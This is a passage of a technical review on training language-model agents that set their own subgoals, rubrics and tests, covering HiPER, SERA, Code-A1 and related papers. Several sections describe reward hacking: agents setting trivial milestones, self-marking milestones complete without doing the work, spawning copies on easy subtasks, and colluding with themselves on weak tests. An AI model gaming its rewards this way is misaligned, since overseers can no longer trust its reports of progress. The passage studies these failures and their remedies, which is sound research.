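Other agents choose goals by expected learning progress, which is how fast they are improving at each goal. Suppose an agent's success rate has risen from 98 to 99 percent at opening a page, risen from 20 to 45 percent at adding a member, and stayed at zero at migrating a server. It should practice adding members, because the other goals are too easy or too hard to teach it much. *MAGELLAN* (2025) applies this idea to a language-model agent. The agent estimates its progress across a large set of goals by learning how the goals relate, so people don't have to sort them into categories.

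These methods choose goals for practice, but a milestone also has to be a step toward what the user wants. For example, renaming a project could be the right difficulty for an agent but not help it add members to the project.

### HiPER gives no reward for reaching a subgoal

HiPER (Peng et al., ICML 2026) is the main example of a language-model agent that states its own subgoals. On each turn, the agent must either keep its current subgoal, copying it word for word, or write a new one that it can reach in a few actions.

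In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the agent receives 10 points for completing the whole task and nothing for reaching a subgoal. It loses 0.1 points for a turn in the wrong format and, in the best version, 0.3 points for a turn in which it keeps its subgoal. Nothing checks whether the agent reached the subgoal. In one example, the agent sets out to "find and cool a cup", searches three countertops, picks up the cup, and immediately switches to a new subgoal before cooling it. The switch is sensible, but a reward for completed subgoals would have given the agent nothing for it.

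The subgoals affect training by changing how the algorithm assigns credit. HiPER uses a form of PPO (proximal policy optimization), in which a second model, called the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. HiPER's critic makes one estimate for an agent about to choose a new subgoal and another for an agent continuing with its current one. The algorithm then gives separate credit for planning, acting and switching. Ignoring penalties, discounting and later subgoals, it works like this:

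- The choice of a subgoal gets credit for the change in the estimate by the next switch. If the estimate rises from 5 to 8 while the agent pursues "find a cup", that subgoal gets +3.
- Each action gets credit for the change in the estimate that follows it. Opening the cupboard that contains the cup gets more than opening an empty one.
- The decision to keep or switch gets credit from comparing the two estimates. Suppose the agent is holding the cup, and the critic expects 8 points if it chooses a new subgoal and 6 if it continues with "find a cup". If the agent had a 25 percent chance of switching, then switching gets (1 − 0.25) × 2 = +1.5 and keeping gets (0 − 0.25) × 2 = −0.5.

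A subgoal therefore gets credit for making the whole task more likely to succeed, whether or not the agent completes the subgoal. An easy subgoal that doesn't help with the task gets no credit, provided the critic's estimates are accurate.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER completed 97.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3 percent of WebShop tasks, compared with 90.8 and 75.2 percent for GiGPO. It also passed 80 percent on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while PPO and GRPO took about 140.

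To find out how much of the gain came from stating subgoals, Peng and colleagues gave the other methods the same prompt. The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld tasks that a 1.5-billion-parameter model completed, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks for subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
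| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER | – | 95.3 |

Stating subgoals made the untrained model worse and did little for GRPO, but it accounts for about half of the gap between PPO and HiPER. The rest comes from the separate credit and the penalty for keeping a subgoal. Without the penalty, HiPER completed 76.6 percent of tasks, fewer than PPO with the same prompt, so the separate credit didn't help by itself in this test.

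The penalty for keeping subgoals is also large. Over 34 turns it adds up to 10.2 points before discounting, which is more than the reward for success, and an ALFWorld attempt can last 50 turns. The agent benefits from switching subgoals even when it has finished nothing.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports behavior that fits this incentive in smaller models trained with HiPER's published code. By the end of training, the agent was replacing a subgoal after a single turn on 55 percent of ALFWorld turns and 60 percent of WebShop turns, so many of its subgoals did little more than describe the next action.

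Their remedy adds a small penalty for replacing a subgoal after one turn or keeping it for much longer than eight turns. The penalty applies only to the decision to keep or switch. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 83.3 to 91.4 percent on ALFWorld and from 61.4 to 69.3 percent on WebShop, and subgoals lasted three to four turns on average. One of the HiPER runs had ended with almost no readable keep-or-switch decisions, so some of the gain may come from preventing such breakdowns.

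In *HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the agent also judges whether it has completed each subgoal, but it earns no reward for saying so. When it declares a subgoal complete, a short entry replaces the detailed record of that stretch in its memory, so it has less old text to distract it. A false claim of completion therefore deletes details that the agent may still need. The agent's reward is the final outcome minus penalties for errors that simple rules can detect, such as naming an object that isn't there or repeating an action that gets the same response. The researchers chose these penalties partly to reduce reward hacking.

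Designs that reward only the outcome still need some successes to learn from. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on WebShop, where it initially succeeded 0.3 percent of the time. All three HiPER runs finished at zero, but the team's own version finished at about 15 percent, so an agent can sometimes learn well from rare successes.

### Why an agent rewarded for its own milestones sets easy ones

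Suppose instead that the GitLab agent writes its own milestones and earns 0.4 times the share it reaches, plus 1 for success. It fails all eight of its attempts. In four of them, it writes the four sensible milestones and reaches two. In the other four, it writes "read the task" and "look at the page", and reaches both.

The first four attempts, which used sensible lists, each earn 0.2, and the others, which used easy lists, each earn 0.4. GRPO therefore gives the first four an advantage of −1 and the others +1. Training moves the agent towards writing easy lists, although the attempts that used them came no closer to finishing the project.

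If the agent also decides which milestones it has reached, it doesn't need to set easy ones. It can write the four sensible milestones, mark them all complete and earn 0.4 without doing any of the work. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes these self-assessments as a proxy reward that agents can hack, and argues that more capable agents will exploit it more effectively.

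A reward for success counteracts the incentive to set easy milestones, but it is less effective when successes are rare, which is when the agent most needs milestones. Suppose sensible lists of milestones lead to success 30 percent of the time, and the agent completes 60 percent of each list on average. Easy lists lead to success 10 percent of the time, and the agent always completes them. If a success earns 1 and milestones have weight *w*, sensible lists earn 0.3 + 0.6*w* on average and easy ones earn 0.1 + *w*, so sensible lists earn more as long as *w* is below 0.5. Early in training, the success rates might be only 3 and 1 percent. With the same completion rates, *w* would then have to be below 0.05.

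In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), an agent learned to set itself easy goals. The agent can split a task into subtasks and give each one to a new copy of itself, which can split its subtask further. In one experiment with crafting tasks, the agent earned 1 for completing its own task and 0.4 for every subtask that its copies completed, so three trivial subtasks earned more than the task itself. The agent learned to launch many copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate fell sharply after 40 training steps.

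Training stayed stable when the bonus depended on the share of subtasks completed instead of the number. The agent could then gain at most 0.4, however many copies it launched. This removes the reason to create more subtasks, but the agent still has a reason to make them easy, since a single trivial subtask earns the full bonus. The experiment lasted only 50 steps, so a slower drift towards easy subtasks might not have shown up.

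In their main crafting experiments, Gandhi and colleagues removed the bonus. Each copy earned reward for completing the subtask it received, but the agent that set the subtask earned reward only for its own task, so setting an easy subtask brought it no direct reward.

These experiments also provide evidence that rewarding self-set subgoals can help. In a separate comparison, agents completed 89 percent of test tasks when each copy earned reward for its own subtask, and 79 percent when every copy received the reward for the whole task. A program could check exactly whether a copy had crafted its item, but the researchers had to use GPT-5-mini as the judge for tasks that involved reading long documents or searching the web.

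### A separate checker can still face an easy test

A separate checker stops the agent from approving its own work, but the agent can still give the checker a list that is easy to satisfy. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in models that follow written instructions, not in agents that act over many turns. An 8-billion-parameter model writes a list of criteria, called a rubric, and then its answer, and another model checks the answer against the rubric.

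Yu and colleagues expected the model to write only a few trivial criteria, so they added a reward for the number of criteria, which was highest at ten and fell to zero at five or fifteen. When they removed this reward, the average number of criteria on a set of open-ended tasks fell from 8.3 to 4.5, and the share of expert criteria that the answers met fell from 50.1 to 45.6 percent. The model had begun to merge separate requirements into a few vague ones. Rewarding the count prevented this, but ten trivial criteria earn the same count reward as ten useful ones.

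The researchers also compared the model's own criteria with reference criteria from a dataset. The table shows the average score on three instruction-following tests and how accurately another model judged answers using the trained model's criteria.

| Criteria used for the reward | Instruction-following score | Accuracy of a judge using the model's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 56.8 | 74.6 |
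| The model's own | 57.2 | 68.1 |
| Both | 57.9 | 73.6 |

Training only on its own criteria made the model worse at writing criteria, even as its answers improved. A judge was 71.3 percent accurate with criteria from the original, untrained model, and less accurate with criteria from the trained one. On the open-ended tasks, the trained model's answers met 43.0 percent of expert criteria, compared with 47.8 percent after training on reference criteria. Neither drawback shows in the first column, which by itself suggests that the model could do without reference criteria.

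This took only about 90 steps of reinforcement learning, after the model had learned from examples that Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the trained model writes rubrics for its own further training. If the rubrics get worse in one round of such a loop, the next round starts from worse criteria.

### Rewarding a tester for finding mistakes

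For programming tasks, the agent's own milestones can be tests. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-A1* that a model rewarded for both its code and its tests will collude with itself. If it can see the code while writing the tests, it can choose trivial ones that the code is sure to pass.

To solve this, they train two models from the same starting point. One earns reward for writing code that passes tests, and the other for writing valid tests that the code fails. They check every test against a known correct solution, so the tester can't earn reward for a test that requires a wrong answer.

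Weighting these two goals equally worked best. The tester settled on trivial tests when it was rewarded only for valid tests, and its training became unstable when it was rewarded only for exposing mistakes.

With 7-billion-parameter models, the method averaged 70.7 percent on three programming benchmarks. Training on human-written tests gave 70.4 percent, as did training a single model to write both code and tests. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, the figures were 57.0, 56.2 and 55.9 percent respectively. These gaps are small, so they are better evidence that generated tests can match human-written ones than that they can beat them. The single model couldn't see its code while writing tests, so the experiment doesn't measure how much damage collusion would do.

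Coding agents can write good tests when they are not training on them. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests caught 75 percent of deliberately planted bugs, Cursor's 65 percent and Codex's 55 percent, compared with 57 percent for human-written tests. Between 8 and 14 percent of the agents' tests tested nothing useful, compared with 14 percent of the human-written ones. The danger in training therefore comes more from the incentive to write weak tests than from a lack of skill.

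### Fixing the criteria before the attempt

If an agent can write its milestones after an attempt, it can list whatever it did. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SERA, a method built on Gandhi and colleagues' system. To prevent this problem, SERA has an agent write a rubric, with a weight for each criterion, before it gives a subtask to a copy of itself. The agent can't change the rubric once the copy begins.

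Afterwards, a separate call to the same model scores the copy's work. The copy's reward is zero if it did not complete the subtask, and otherwise the weighted average of its scores on the criteria. For example, if criteria with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 get scores of 1, 1 and 0.5, the reward is 0.9.

Freezing the rubric doesn't stop the agent from choosing easy criteria beforehand, so SERA also trains the agent to write better ones. When the agent hands over a subtask, the system saves the environment's state and runs several attempts from that point. A program or an outside model determines which attempts succeeded. The rubric receives a higher reward if it scores the successes above the failures by a set margin.

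Suppose the subtask is to add three users to the GitLab project. One attempt adds all three and another adds only two. A rubric that checks only whether the copy opened the members page might score both attempts 1. With a margin of 0.2, its penalty is 0.2 − 1 + 1 = 0.2. A rubric that checks whether all three users are members could score the attempts 1 and 0, and would get no penalty.

This penalizes easy criteria but not easy subtasks. If every attempt at a subtask succeeds, the algorithm skips the group because there are no failures to compare. SERA therefore has a separate reward for dividing the task well. Each handover earns credit in proportion to the share of the smallest pieces of work that came from it, or nothing if the whole task fails. The rule counts all these pieces equally, so an agent could still increase the credit for a handover by splitting its subtask into many trivial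 pieces.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on crafting tasks and on text games that require several agents to coordinate. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Reward for subtasks | Crafting | Text games |
|---|---|---|
| Success according to an outside checker | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| Agent's own rubric, without rubric training | 72.3 | 51.1 |
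| Agent's own rubric, with rubric training | 74.8 | 60.3 |
| The same, with the reward for dividing the task well | 74.3 | 65.1 |

The untrained rubrics were also frozen but did no better than the outside checker on the text games, so freezing the rubric was not enough. Most of the improvement on those games came after training tied the rubrics to verified results. The reward for dividing the task helped only on the text games, where the subtasks depend more on one another.

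The kind of rubric training also matters. In one test on the crafting tasks, the researchers added a reward for rubrics that gave a wide spread of scores, without checking whether successful attempts scored higher. Such a rubric can rank failed attempts above successful ones, and the success rate fell from 74.8 to 65.8 percent.

Lyu and colleagues argue that learning to judge subtasks also makes the model better at solving them. To isolate this effect, they trained the model to write rubrics but kept the outside checker's verdict as the reward for subtasks. Success rose by 3.5 points on crafting but fell by 6.3 points on the text games. At least on the text games, the benefit seems to come from using the better rubrics as rewards.

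The SERA paper acknowledges that an agent that writes and applies its own rubric could still learn to inflate its scores. SERA reduces this incentive by rewarding the rubric's text only for ranking attempts correctly, not for giving high scores. The step that applies the rubric gets no training signal. But the same model performs every role, so training it to do the work could still change how it scores.

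Freezing can also reduce trajectory coverage. If the agent writes the criterion "open the members page" and its copy adds the users from the command line, the copy loses points even though its route works. Rubric training can discourage such a criterion only if the sampled attempts include a success that the criterion ranks too low.

### Coverage and cost

Agents that set their own milestones have a list for every task from the first attempt, unlike agents whose lists are drawn from demonstrations or from their own successes. But self-set lists may not be useful, because an agent can list only what it understands.

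In Yu and colleagues' open-ended tests, the untrained model's criteria covered 31.5 percent of the expert criteria, and the best trained version's covered 44.2 percent. Diao and colleagues had to penalize subgoals about objects that were not there. If an agent creates a GitLab project with `git push` and doesn't know that the project will be private, it has no reason to add a milestone for checking the project's visibility until it discovers the problem.

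Self-set milestones don't tie the agent to a human route, but they can reinforce its own habits. An agent that knows only the web form will write the form's steps as its milestones. This does limited harm in HiPER, because another route to the goal still earns the same reward for success. In SERA, a copy of the agent that finds another route may get a lower score.

No one has to annotate individual tasks, but HiPER trains a critic alongside the agent, which takes more memory than GRPO. A smaller critic reduces this extra memory. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, reducing the critic from 7 to 1.5 billion parameters lowered success on ALFWorld only from 97.4 to 96.1 percent. With a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, reducing it to 0.5 billion lowered success from 95.3 to 87.5 percent.

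SERA still uses an outside judge, but less often. On the text games, it called the judge about 36,000 times during training, compared with 148,000 when the judge scored every subtask. The judge's input fell from 634 million to 125 million tokens. At the GPT-4o prices that Kim and colleagues used for Web-Shepherd, that would reduce the bill from about $3,400 to $700. But the developer has to use the agent's own model for routine scoring and run extra attempts to train the rubrics, which requires an environment that can return to a saved state.
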